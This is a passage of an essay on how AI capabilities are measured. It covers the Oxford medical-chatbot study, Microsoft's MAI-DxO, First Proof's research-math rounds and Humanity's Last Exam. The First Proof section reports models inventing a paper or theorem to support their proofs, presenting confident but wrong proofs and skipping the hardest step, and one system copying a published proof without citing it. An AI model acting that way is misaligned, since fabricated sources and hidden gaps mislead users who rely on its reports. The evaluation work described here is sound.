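The gap between the models and their users is harder to interpret. Answers were supposed to list all relevant conditions, and a longer list is more likely to include a correct one. A chatbot can easily write a long list, but participants, who earned £2.25 each, named only 1.33 conditions on average. The question about care allows a fairer comparison, because people and models both picked one of five options. The models alone averaged 56.3% on it, at least 12 points more than any group of people using them, although Llama 3's lead over its own users could be due to chance. List length matters less when comparing chatbot users with the control group, because both groups answered the same questions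 for the same pay.

### Where the information was lost

When given the full case, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversation with participants, GPT-4o mentioned one in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. Participants named one in their final answer less than 34.5% of the time. On average, the rate fell by about 26 percentage points between the full-case test and the conversations, and by at least 34 more between the conversations and the final answers.

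The researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and only 7 of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones case did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Thirty transcripts is a small sample, so the true share of incomplete first messages could be anywhere from about a third to 70%.

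The models made mistakes too. In two transcripts, the model's first suggestions were correct, but it added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In two others, the model focused on a single term, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the problem. In one conversation, the model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number to a user in the UK.

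Small differences between messages could greatly change the advice. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One also said the headache had started suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly advised emergency care. It advised the other to lie down in a dark room. Sudden onset is an important sign of bleeding around the brain, so it was a reason for more urgent advice. But advising rest was dangerous even without that detail, because the other symptoms can also mean meningitis.

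Participants often failed to pick out the right condition even when a chatbot suggested it. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions participants gave as their final answers, 38.7% were on the list, only slightly better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random.

Professionals can have similar trouble. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians who used a language model diagnosed only slightly better than those who didn't, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

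### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict this

MedQA is a benchmark made from medical licensing exams. The researchers selected 236 of its questions that covered the conditions in their ten cases. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark. But a model's exam score on a topic was largely unrelated to how well people did with that model on the matching case. In several instances, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered the case correctly.

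The main reason is that models get different information from the public than from exams. Exam questions, like the full cases that the models handled well, contain everything their writers thought relevant. Members of the public choose what to mention, often without knowing which symptoms matter. Doctors learn to ask for the missing facts, but an exam that supplies them cannot test this skill. It also cannot test whether a patient understands the advice, so exam scores are limited evidence of how well a model would help the public.

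The study does not show that exam scores are useless for choosing between models. It compared only three models, and their users all did about equally badly. Some of the exam scores were also unreliable because they were based on very few questions. Only six questions concerned tinnitus, for example.

Simulated patients did not reproduce the results of real people, even though they also took part in a conversation. The researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it each case and had it consult the three models in a total of 300 conversations. These simulated patients chose the right care 57.3% of the time, almost the same as the models did alone with the full case. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well below the 95% the models achieved alone but far above the rate for real people.

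The simulation was also a poor guide to which cases people would find difficult. If simulated patients did 30 points better at choosing care in one case than in another, real participants tended to do only 6 to 10 points better, with a wide margin of error. There was no clear relationship between simulated and real performance at naming conditions. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right care or all chose the wrong care, which is unsurprising because all ten were the same model reading the same text. Real people varied much more. Several mainly asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", and one withheld information to test the chatbot.

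The participants were acting out written cases, so they read their symptoms in clear prose and had no pain or fear to distract them. Real patients may describe their symptoms less clearly, but they can answer questions that a written case doesn't cover.

### Microsoft's test with simulated cases

A study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, and announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), reports much more favourable findings. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, starts with questions about the patient's history and physical examination, then orders tests and revises its working diagnosis as results arrive.

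Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe an earlier version in detail. One language model plays five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of three likely diagnoses, and the second chooses the tests that best distinguish between them. Of the other three, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one looks for cheaper tests and one checks the reasoning for consistency.

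No patients took part. A separate language model, the "gatekeeper", had the full case file and answered questions in clinical language. If MAI-DxO ordered a test that was not in the file, the gatekeeper generated a plausible result. Another model graded the final diagnosis. Physicians in the comparison group questioned the same gatekeeper. Nori and colleagues had physicians review 508 of the gatekeeper's replies. The reviewers found eight that were potentially problematic but none that gave away the diagnosis.

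ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On 325 emergency department records, MAI-DxO was right 80.3% of the time and the physicians 46.8%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that physicians without references got 22% of the difficult cases right. Comparisons between people and machines therefore depend on which resources the people may use.

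The size of the lead also depended on the choice of cases. It was 47 points on the journal's cases but about 34 on the emergency records, mostly because the physicians did better on those records. Difficult journal cases normally go to specialists or teams of doctors, and the study included neither.

Contamination may have raised scores on the journal's cases, which were published between 2017 and 2025. For the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues kept the 56 most recent cases hidden during development, partly because many were newer than the models' training data. A model from 2026 may have seen those as well. Emergency records are less likely to be on the web, so contamination is less likely to explain the 80.3%.

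| | Oxford experiment | Microsoft study |
|---|---|---|
| Who describes the symptoms | A member of the public who has read the case | A language model with the whole file |
| Who gives the final answer | The member of the public | The AI system |
| Cases | 10, mostly common conditions | 304 difficult cases and 325 emergency records |
| Comparison group | People using their usual sources | Generalist physicians |
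| Who ran it | Mainly university researchers | The developer |

The two sets of results are compatible. Even the Oxford team's older models did well at naming conditions when they had all the facts. Microsoft's study adds good evidence that a system can collect those facts by questioning a cooperative source with complete information. The study cannot show how well the system would do with a frightened patient who gives vague answers, or whether that patient would follow its advice. The Oxford experiment shows what people got out of three general chatbots in 2024, but it did not test the best system a developer could build for them.

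Neither study measured anyone's health. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO. Researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who examine the same patients independently. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft has not given a start date.

### Old models

Outside studies often describe models that developers have already replaced. Bean and colleagues at Oxford collected their data between 21 August and 14 October 2024 and released a preprint in April 2025. The journal *Nature Medicine* received the paper in May and accepted it in October. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* appeared online on 9 February 2026, almost 16 months after data collection ended. More than six of those months passed before the journal received the paper, so faster peer review would have removed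 only part of the delay. Other papers may be faster or slower. A similar delay would matter more in mathematics, where results change by the month.

OpenAI announced o3 about two months after the data collection ended. Given the same simple prompt, GPT-4o was right on 49.3% of Microsoft's journal cases and o3 on 78.6%. By the time *Nature Medicine* published the experiment, OpenAI had also released GPT-5.

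But public statements about the study presented its findings as current. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes chatbots, in the present tense, as a risk to people seeking medical advice. In a summary for general readers, Bean and colleagues wrote that chatbots "still make terrible doctors".

Bowman, one of SuperGLUE's makers, had criticised this kind of statement years earlier in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). The paper argues that researchers who cite the failures of old models as if they applied to current ones understate what the technology can do. In one of its examples, two researchers in 2017 made reading models fail on SQuAD by adding distracting sentences to the passages. Other researchers went on citing this as a general weakness of language models, although newer models did much better on the altered passages.

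Bowman thought underclaiming could do harm. Researchers who are wrong about what models can do lose credibility, which makes it harder to warn about the harms that models do cause. Understating progress also leaves society less prepared for more capable systems. Bowman recommended being careful with claims about what models can't do. Researchers can still report failures if they make clear which models failed.

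This criticism applies more to the publicity than to the paper, in which Bean and colleagues call their result a lower bound and say that newer models will probably do better on medical benchmarks. "Terrible doctors" also poorly describes models that named a relevant condition in 95% of full cases, though their advice on where to seek care was much weaker.

The experiment is still relevant despite its age, because much of the failure happened in conversation, and more medical knowledge would not necessarily fix that. Newer models may help people more by asking better questions and giving clearer recommendations. Bean and colleagues think it just as possible that better models would only widen the gap between what a model can do alone and what people get from it.

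### Plain prompts

Outside testers can also underestimate a model by using it too simply. The Microsoft preprint gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. With a basic prompt, o3 got 78.6% of the journal cases right, and MAI-DxO's most accurate configuration raised that to 85.5%. Across models from several companies, the average gain was 11 points, so an academic who tried only the basic prompt would have underestimated the models' best performance by about that much on average.

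DoNews' *Top Journal Vindicates "AI Doctors"* (2026) describes a case from the newer study in which the extra steps helped. The patient had repeated falls, weak legs, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 with a basic prompt focused on nerve problems and missed the cause. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums to the patient's stomach surgery and lack of fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

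These figures come from one benchmark and were reported by the company that built the system, so they don't show how weak academic elicitation usually is. Some academic tests, such as Baumann and colleagues' labelling study with its 20-token answers, have probably underestimated performance by more.

Using a newer model seems to improve diagnosis more than changing the prompt. Moving from GPT-4o to o3 added 29 points, more than twice the average gain from MAI-DxO. According to a Ukrainian news report, Sizov's *Microsoft says its AI outperforms doctors' diagnoses in difficult cases* (2026), much of the improvement in the 2026 study also came from stronger underlying models, and the best results came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

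An experiment on how the public uses general chatbots should let participants type what they like, because few people with a bad headache would write an elaborate prompt. The same experiment would be an unfair test of a purpose-built medical service that interviews its users.

### Repeating the experiment

Developers' papers are slow to come out too. About 16 months passed between Microsoft's preprint and the *Science* paper, but the later paper included results for much newer models. That kind of test is easy to update because researchers can run a new model on the stored cases, whereas an experiment with the public needs new participants each time.

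That need not cost much. At the original rate of £2.25 per person, a group of 300 people doing two cases each would cost £675, plus recruitment fees and the researchers' time. With 600 answers from people using a new chatbot and 600 from a control group, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about eight percentage points. They could post the results within weeks, before submitting the paper to a journal.

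Repeating the study would require new cases, since the original ones and the doctors' answers are now online and may be in newer models' training data. It would also require a new control group, because many people who search the web for their symptoms would now see an AI-written summary above the results, which few did in 2024. Otherwise, the experiment would partly compare one AI system with another.

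## First Proof, a test set by research mathematicians

First Proof, a test run by outside researchers, measures whether AI can prove statements that arise in mathematicians' own research. Its organisers first ran it in February 2026 and repeated it in June and October with new questions and newer models.

Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) set the first ten questions in *First Proof*. The eleven organisers include Martin Hairer, who holds a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Ten of them contributed one question each, on subjects from algebraic topology to numerical linear algebra. Most questions were lemmas, smaller results used to prove bigger ones. Each contributor had an unpublished proof of about five pages or less.

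On 5 February the organisers posted the questions and encrypted answers. Anyone could try the questions until 13 February, when the organisers released the answers. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers soon found that some submitted proofs were nearly impossible to check, and that they often couldn't tell how much of the work the AI had done alone. They set up a non-profit foundation and tightened the rules.

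| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest proof by the question's author | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the AI systems | Anyone | The organisers | The organisers |
| Time allowed | About a week | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Human help | Against the rules, but nobody checked | None | None |
| Who judged the proofs | Informal online discussion | 30 expert referees | 30 expert referees |
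| Systems formally graded | None | 4 | 5 |

### What hidden answers protect against

A model cannot have learned an answer that nobody has published, so the organisers could allow web searches, which many tests forbid. They had to keep the questions from leaking while they tested them on commercial models. In February they turned off the setting that lets companies train on users' conversations, though by their reading Google still kept the data for three days and OpenAI for 30. In June they used a service that promised not to keep any data.

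Similar results can be public even when the answer is hidden. A sketch of the proof for Hairer's question was on his website, and one model cited it as if it were a detailed proof. Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that a proof nearly identical to the ninth answer also already existed.

The protection also ends when the answers are published. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) tested a new system on the October questions after their release. It kept the system offline, but a language model graded the results by comparing them with the published answers and did not review the proofs, so the grades are not comparable with the referees' scores.

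First Proof also takes the choice of questions away from developers. One organiser, Daniel Spielman of Yale, complained to Scientific American that almost all papers about people using language models come from the companies that make them. The February test had no funding, and none of the organisers worked for or advised an AI company. The later rounds accepted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic. In June this money helped pay for creating the questions and judging the answers, but none of it went to the organisers. The foundation publishes the questions, proofs, referees' reports and computer logs, so outsiders can look for signs of favouritism.

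FrontierMath's answers are numbers or formulas that a computer can check. First Proof asks for whole proofs, which avoids the bias toward problems with such answers, but experts have to read the proofs.

### February

The organisers tried the first questions on Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. They got a confidently worded proof for every question, but only the proofs for the ninth and tenth were correct. The tenth proof was better than the one by Tamara Kolda, who wrote the question, because it needed less computation. Kolda traced its main idea to an older paper that the model had not cited.

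Some of the wrong answers solved an easier problem. The third question asked for a random process that settles into a particular pattern, but did not allow the process to be built from the formulas for that pattern. The models offered a textbook method that uses those formulas. In one run on the fifth question, a model made up a paper and credited it with the result. ChatGPT admitted that it could not answer the sixth.

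OpenAI posted ten attempts by its newest internal models, which had received "expert feedback" from mathematicians. Its chief scientist thought six were probably correct, though others soon found possible gaps in at least one of those. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos counted two "AI-solved" questions, subject to checking, and warned that one prompt is not enough. The organisers' own trials may therefore have underestimated the models. OpenAI's total includes an unknown amount of human help, so the February round produced no reliable score for AI working alone.

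### June

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the second round, which tested four systems. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received each question once with a short prompt from OpenAI. The other three, built by university teams, were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times to plan, write and check a proof. ProofCouncil and UCLA Moonshot relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

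Two or three referees read each answer without knowing which system had produced it. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical gap counted as minor if the referee was confident that an expert could fix it and that nobody would need to check the correction. Referees could not fail a correct proof for poor writing or missing citations.

| Question | Time people needed | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | ProofCouncil | UCLA Moonshot | Momus |
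|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability | Several days | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 2. Paper band | About 4 years, on and off, for the original problem | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 3. Probability | Not given | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 4. Metric geometry | About 2 weeks, part-time | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 5. Random processes | 4–5 weeks | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 6. Lattices | 4–5 months | Pass | No answer | Pass | Fail |
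| 7. Topology | A few hours | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 8. Matroids | Not given | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 9. Combinatorics | Not given | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 10. Operator algebras | 2–3 weeks for a strong graduate student (estimate) | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| **Passes** | | **5** | **6** | **5** | **1** |
| **Cost** | | **$117** | **$3,186** | **$4,799** | **about $1,014** |

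ProofCouncil gave no answer to the sixth question because of repeated errors in OpenAI's service. Timeouts also disrupted Momus, so its single pass may understate what it could do.

The time people needed did not reliably predict which questions would be hard for the systems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered the sixth question essentially flawlessly for $11, although the mathematicians who wrote it had worked seriously on the problem for months. Those who wrote the eighth gave a sufficiently advanced system a 40–50% chance of completing the hardest step, but all four systems failed.

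The total doesn't fully reflect how impressive ProofCouncil's answer to the fifth question was. The answer used a different approach from the human proof and proved a somewhat stronger result along the way. All three referees rated it essentially flawless.

### How short can a paper band be?

The second question starts with a Möbius band, the one-sided loop made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and taping its ends together. Making one is easy with a long, thin strip and hard with a short, wide one.

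For a strip one unit wide, the limit is √3, or about 1.73 units. A strip of that length with slanted ends divides into three equal-sided triangles. Folding along the creases stacks the triangles and brings the two ends together in the right way. The layers then lie flat against one another, so the result is not quite a proper band, but a slightly longer strip will make one. Richard Schwartz of Brown University proved that no strip of length √3 or less will work, confirming a 1977 conjecture.

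For First Proof, Schwartz replaced the paper with a band of flat triangles that change shape. Each triangle's edge along the border of the strip must shrink, and its two edges across the strip must stretch. The task was to prove that √3 is still the limit. The proof must show that no shorter band exists and also construct bands arbitrarily close to the limit. For the first part, Schwartz's own solution is to find two lines across the strip that end up at right angles in the same plane, without overlapping, and then work out how long the strip must be to fit both.

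Schwartz chose this version so that a system could not simply quote the published theorem. Three of the four systems adapted the published proof to the new setting. A good graduate student who knew the proof could also have done this fairly quickly. ProofCouncil followed parts of the proof line by line, down to the labels, without citing it. The referees thought a journal would probably have rejected such a paper immediately, but the way ProofCouncil constructed a band from six triangles surprised them. The passes are good evidence that these systems can find and adapt a difficult argument, but weaker evidence that they could have invented it.

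### Wrong proofs that look right

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro based its answer to the fourth question on a theorem that it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who wrote the question. The paper contains no such theorem. The invented theorem was essentially the statement that ChatGPT had to prove, so the rest of the proof was easy.

The mistake in its answer to the fifth question was harder to catch, and the referees thought a non-expert could easily miss it. The answer cited a real result but stated that it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", which in mathematics allows exceptions. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions.

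Abouzaid and colleagues report that referees often saw the systems prove routine steps in great detail and then pass over the hardest one with a phrase such as "standard arguments". Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, makes a similar complaint in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. He says models exaggerate what published results show, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation.

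AI checkers could not yet reliably replace referees. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a checker that rejected a shortened version of an invalid proof in nine of ten runs. But it failed to approve a valid proof in three runs and approved it only after the researchers supplied a missing assumption and a sketch of the solution.

### October

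The third round produced much higher scores. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, answered nine of the ten questions correctly. GPT-6 Astra on its own answered seven, at a total cost of $36. At least one system solved each question.

The other three systems did worse. MerLean, a harness from an academic team, got four right, and Anthropic's Siege got three. Humanize, which used the open-weight model Kimi K3, cost about $2,000 and got none right. The referees now scored correctness from −1 to 1, so that a wrong answer would score lower than no answer. Siege declined five questions and got three of the other five right.

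First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that MerLean, which also used GPT-6 Astra, solved three fewer questions than the model did alone. A tester who had tried only MerLean would have badly underestimated the model.

Ten questions are too few to measure the improvement precisely. Even if they were a random sample, a score of seven out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate between about 35% and 93%. The questions were also different each time, so part of the gain since June may come from an easier set. First Proof says that ProofCouncil answered two more questions than in June, but the June report gives its score as six, which makes the increase three. The organisers may have been allowing for the question it lost to technical errors.

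Still, 30 independent referees confirmed that public systems could solve most of a set of unpublished research questions without human help, so an outside test can support developers' claims as well as undermine them. But the referees also found weaknesses that a count of correct answers would miss. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cited earlier work adequately, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's.

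### 372 successes from about 4,000 problems

On 6 October, while First Proof's organisers were preparing to grade the third round, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Almost all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

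The number of successes depends on both the success rate and the number of attempts:

**successes = success rate × attempts**

The 372 successes came from 4,000 attempts, a rate of about 9%. A much weaker model with a 1% success rate could have produced 400 successes from 40,000 attempts, and would have looked slightly better if only the successes were listed. OpenAI made the comparison possible by reporting how many problems it had tried.

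The rate also depends on what counts as a success. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried. They also count 90 results among the 500 open problems that AI ranked as most important. The model made progress on 18% of these if it tried all 500, and on a higher share if it tried fewer.

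OpenAI's problems were harder than First Proof's, so these percentages do not mean that the model was worse than the systems First Proof tested. First Proof's questions had short proofs that their authors already knew. Nobody who had tried OpenAI's problems had solved them, so a rate of 9% was an extraordinary result.

The number of attempts also affects how far readers should trust a proof that nobody has checked. Suppose 1% of a model's failures look convincing enough to publish. If it tried 4,000 problems and published 372 proofs, about 37 would be wrong. If it published the same number after trying only 400 problems, fewer than one would be wrong. Computer checking removes this problem, and 42% of OpenAI's results came with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step.

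OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. Leech and colleagues add that 14 other proofs needed repairs, which they consider normal in research mathematics.

AI has since proved far harder results. In November 2026, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean. The conjecture dates from 1859 and has deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided who should receive the prize because its rules predate AI.

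Any account of First Proof's findings should therefore include their date. In February, Howlett took the results to mean that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. In June, Scientific American described language models as useful but deeply flawed research assistants. Both articles covered recent tests of public models but were soon out of date. First Proof published the October results less than two weeks after testing ended, a much shorter delay than in the Oxford experiment on medical chatbots.

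### Do mathematicians choose harder questions?

Abouzaid and colleagues overstated the case when they wrote that the February questions came from the "true distribution" of questions that mathematicians work on. Ten people each contributed one question from their own research, and the organisers tried about 20 candidates on AI models before choosing. The June authors came from a wider group, but for practical reasons most worked in the United States.

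Some of the selection probably lowers the scores. The June organisers wanted questions that needed an unusual idea, and they tested candidate questions on several models, though not on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Those models solved none of the ten questions in the final set. This method resembles SuperGLUE's BERT rule and has the same drawback once newer models arrive.

The screening itself had a limited effect because it removed only two candidate questions. In both cases, a model had found published work that made the answer easy. If ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had also received those two questions and solved both, its score would have risen from 50% to 58%. Nobody knows how many other questions the authors held back because they expected a model to solve them.

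Other rules probably raise the scores, because every question has a precise statement, a fairly short proof and an answer that somebody has already found. Mathematicians also spend much of their time deciding what to ask, inventing definitions and working on problems they never solve. First Proof's organisers say they do not yet know how to test the first two of these. The selection biases therefore work in opposite directions, and we cannot tell from the published scores which is larger.

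The organisers could measure part of the bias by drawing the final questions at random from all suitable candidates, or by running the same systems on those they leave out. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on randomly sampled conjectures instead. This avoids hand-picking, but an open conjecture has no hidden proof for a referee to consult.

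## Open calls for test questions

Each round of First Proof relied on a small group of invited mathematicians. An open call can reach far more people, including experts in subjects the test makers had not thought of. Google researchers led an early one, BIG-bench, which came out in 2022 with 204 tasks from about 450 authors at 132 institutions. The topics included linguistics, childhood development and physics. Contributors submitted their tasks through GitHub, where reviewers commented in public.

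The number of institutions does not show how many of these authors worked outside machine learning. Contributors had to supply each task as a structured data file or a program, which probably put off people who did not code. BIG-bench also focused on tasks its organisers believed were beyond the models of the time, so it was not a sample of ordinary work.

### A thousand exam writers

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) asked for exam questions instead of programs. It was run by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented the benchmark as the "final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), drops the word "final".

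Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed questions, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

The contributors are a much wider group than the few institutions behind most popular datasets, but the organisers still decided which kinds of question to accept. Each question needed a short answer that was easy to check, which ruled out open-ended problems and matters of interpretation. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, and the humanities and social sciences together make up 9%. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports, and another asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone.

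Contributors first had to try their question on several leading models. For a text question, these were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of OpenAI's o1. A question with an exact answer qualified only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still qualify if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. If a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to alter the question, for example by changing the number of choices.

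| Stage | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Attempts to defeat the models | More than 70,000 |
| Questions that defeated them | 13,000 |
| Candidates after expert review | 6,000 |
| Questions in the public exam | 2,500 |

Reviewers with graduate degrees helped contributors improve the 13,000 questions, and a second round of review determined the final set. Reviewers judged whether a question followed the guidelines, but the organisers did not expect them to verify the whole solution. The organisers kept some questions private to check later whether developers had tuned their models to the public ones.

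### What the filter does to scores

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and each attempt is independent. On the first attempt, it answers about 300 correctly. If the test makers remove those questions, the model's score on the remaining 700 is zero. On a second attempt at those 700, it answers about 210 correctly, or 30%. The score rises without any improvement in the model because the test makers kept only the questions it missed the first time.

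Real questions vary in difficulty, so a filter also removes more of the easy ones. If a is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, the question's chance of surviving one attempt is 1 − a. Putting this into the survey formula for selection bias gives

**expected score on a second attempt − E[a] = −Var(a) / (1 − E[a])**

Var(a) measures how much the model's chances vary from question to question. When every question has the same 30% chance, the variance is zero and so is the bias. If half the questions have a 10% chance and half have a 50% chance, the average is still 30%, but the model scores about 24% on a second attempt at the questions it failed. After six independent failures, it would score about 11%. Six models had to fail each of HLE's text questions, but models often fail on the same questions, so these failures lower the score by less than six independent failures would.

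HLE's first results show the same partial recovery. The four main models in the filter scored between 2.7% and 8.0% (o1) on the finished exam. Phan and colleagues attribute these scores to chance variation in the models' answers. They acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design and that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. The 8.0% does not estimate how often o1 could answer experts' questions. Most of the 70,000 attempts failed to produce a qualifying question, which suggests that at least one model could often answer contributors' first ideas.

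The filter can also make models look overconfident. A well-calibrated model is wrong about 10% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, and a test built from questions that models got wrong selects for those errors. Phan and colleagues found that most models reported far more confidence on HLE than their scores justified. This finding fairly describes the models' behaviour on HLE, but it exaggerates how overconfident they would be on unfiltered questions.

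A less strict filter avoids some of these issues. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a hard version of CritPt, a set of 70 research problems in physics. It leaves out only the 30 problems that seven leading models solved in all five attempts, so one lucky answer cannot remove a problem. Scores are still lower than on the full set. A model that solved 42 of the 70 problems, including those 30, would drop from 60% to 30%.

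### Wrong answers survive

A question with a wrong official answer passes this kind of filter easily, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong official answers, and the filter removes 80% of the other 950 because at least one model answers them correctly. Then 190 sound questions survive, along with nearly all of the faulty ones, and the share of questions with wrong answers rises from 5% to about 21%.

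FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for scientists, reported in July 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of HLE's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, and it may be neither a gas nor chemically "noble".

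Phan and colleagues then ran their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and estimated expert disagreement at about 18%. The figure rose to 25% when they counted every question that even one reviewer objected to, so part of the dispute is about how many experts must object for a question to count. For the whole public exam, they estimate disagreement at 15.4%. Some of the disputed answers may be right. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of the old paper or basic concept that settled the matter.

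HLE's physics questions have similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 that needed several steps of physical reasoning and found that 16 of the official answers were wrong or physically impossible.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, checked all 2,500 questions. The team accepted 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Many of the corrections affected only the written solution, which does not count towards a model's score. The table shows accuracy on text questions before and after the corrections. The last two columns cover only the text questions where the team changed the question itself or the official answer.

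| Model | All, before | All, after | Changed, before | Changed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

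The size of the gains implies that the team revised roughly a quarter of the text questions or their answers, though some changes only fixed notation. After correction, every model did better on these questions than on the exam as a whole. The filter would produce this result because an easy question could pass it if the listed answer was wrong.

The corrections may also inflate the models' scores. Zhai and colleagues used models to flag suspicious questions and suggest repairs, so the corrections could favor answers that models tend to give. Human experts made the final decisions, which limits this bias but does not rule it out.

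Without the errors, all seven models scored between 8 and 12 points higher, but their ranking stayed the same. The faulty answers would therefore have badly misled anyone using HLE to measure how far these models were from human experts, though not anyone using it only to compare the models with each other.

The original organisers have since released HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. They cleaned up the original questions with help from researchers in the relevant fields. Artificial Analysis warns that its HLE-Diamond scores are not comparable with its earlier HLE scores, partly because the earlier scores covered only text questions. HLE-Diamond has 272 questions with images, and a model that cannot read images receives only their text but is still scored on all 1,000 questions.

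### From 8% to 74%

HLE was supposed to stay difficult for longer than earlier exams. Instead, the best scores rose more than ninefold in less than two years.

| Date | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | Full exam |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | Full exam |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | Text questions |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% | Text questions |
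| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | With tools |

The first two scores come from Phan and colleagues, the third from Zhai and colleagues, and the fourth from Artificial Analysis. Anthropic reported the last score when it launched Claude Fable 5.2. Because the conditions differ, the table cannot show exactly how much of the increase came from better models and how much from tools such as web search.

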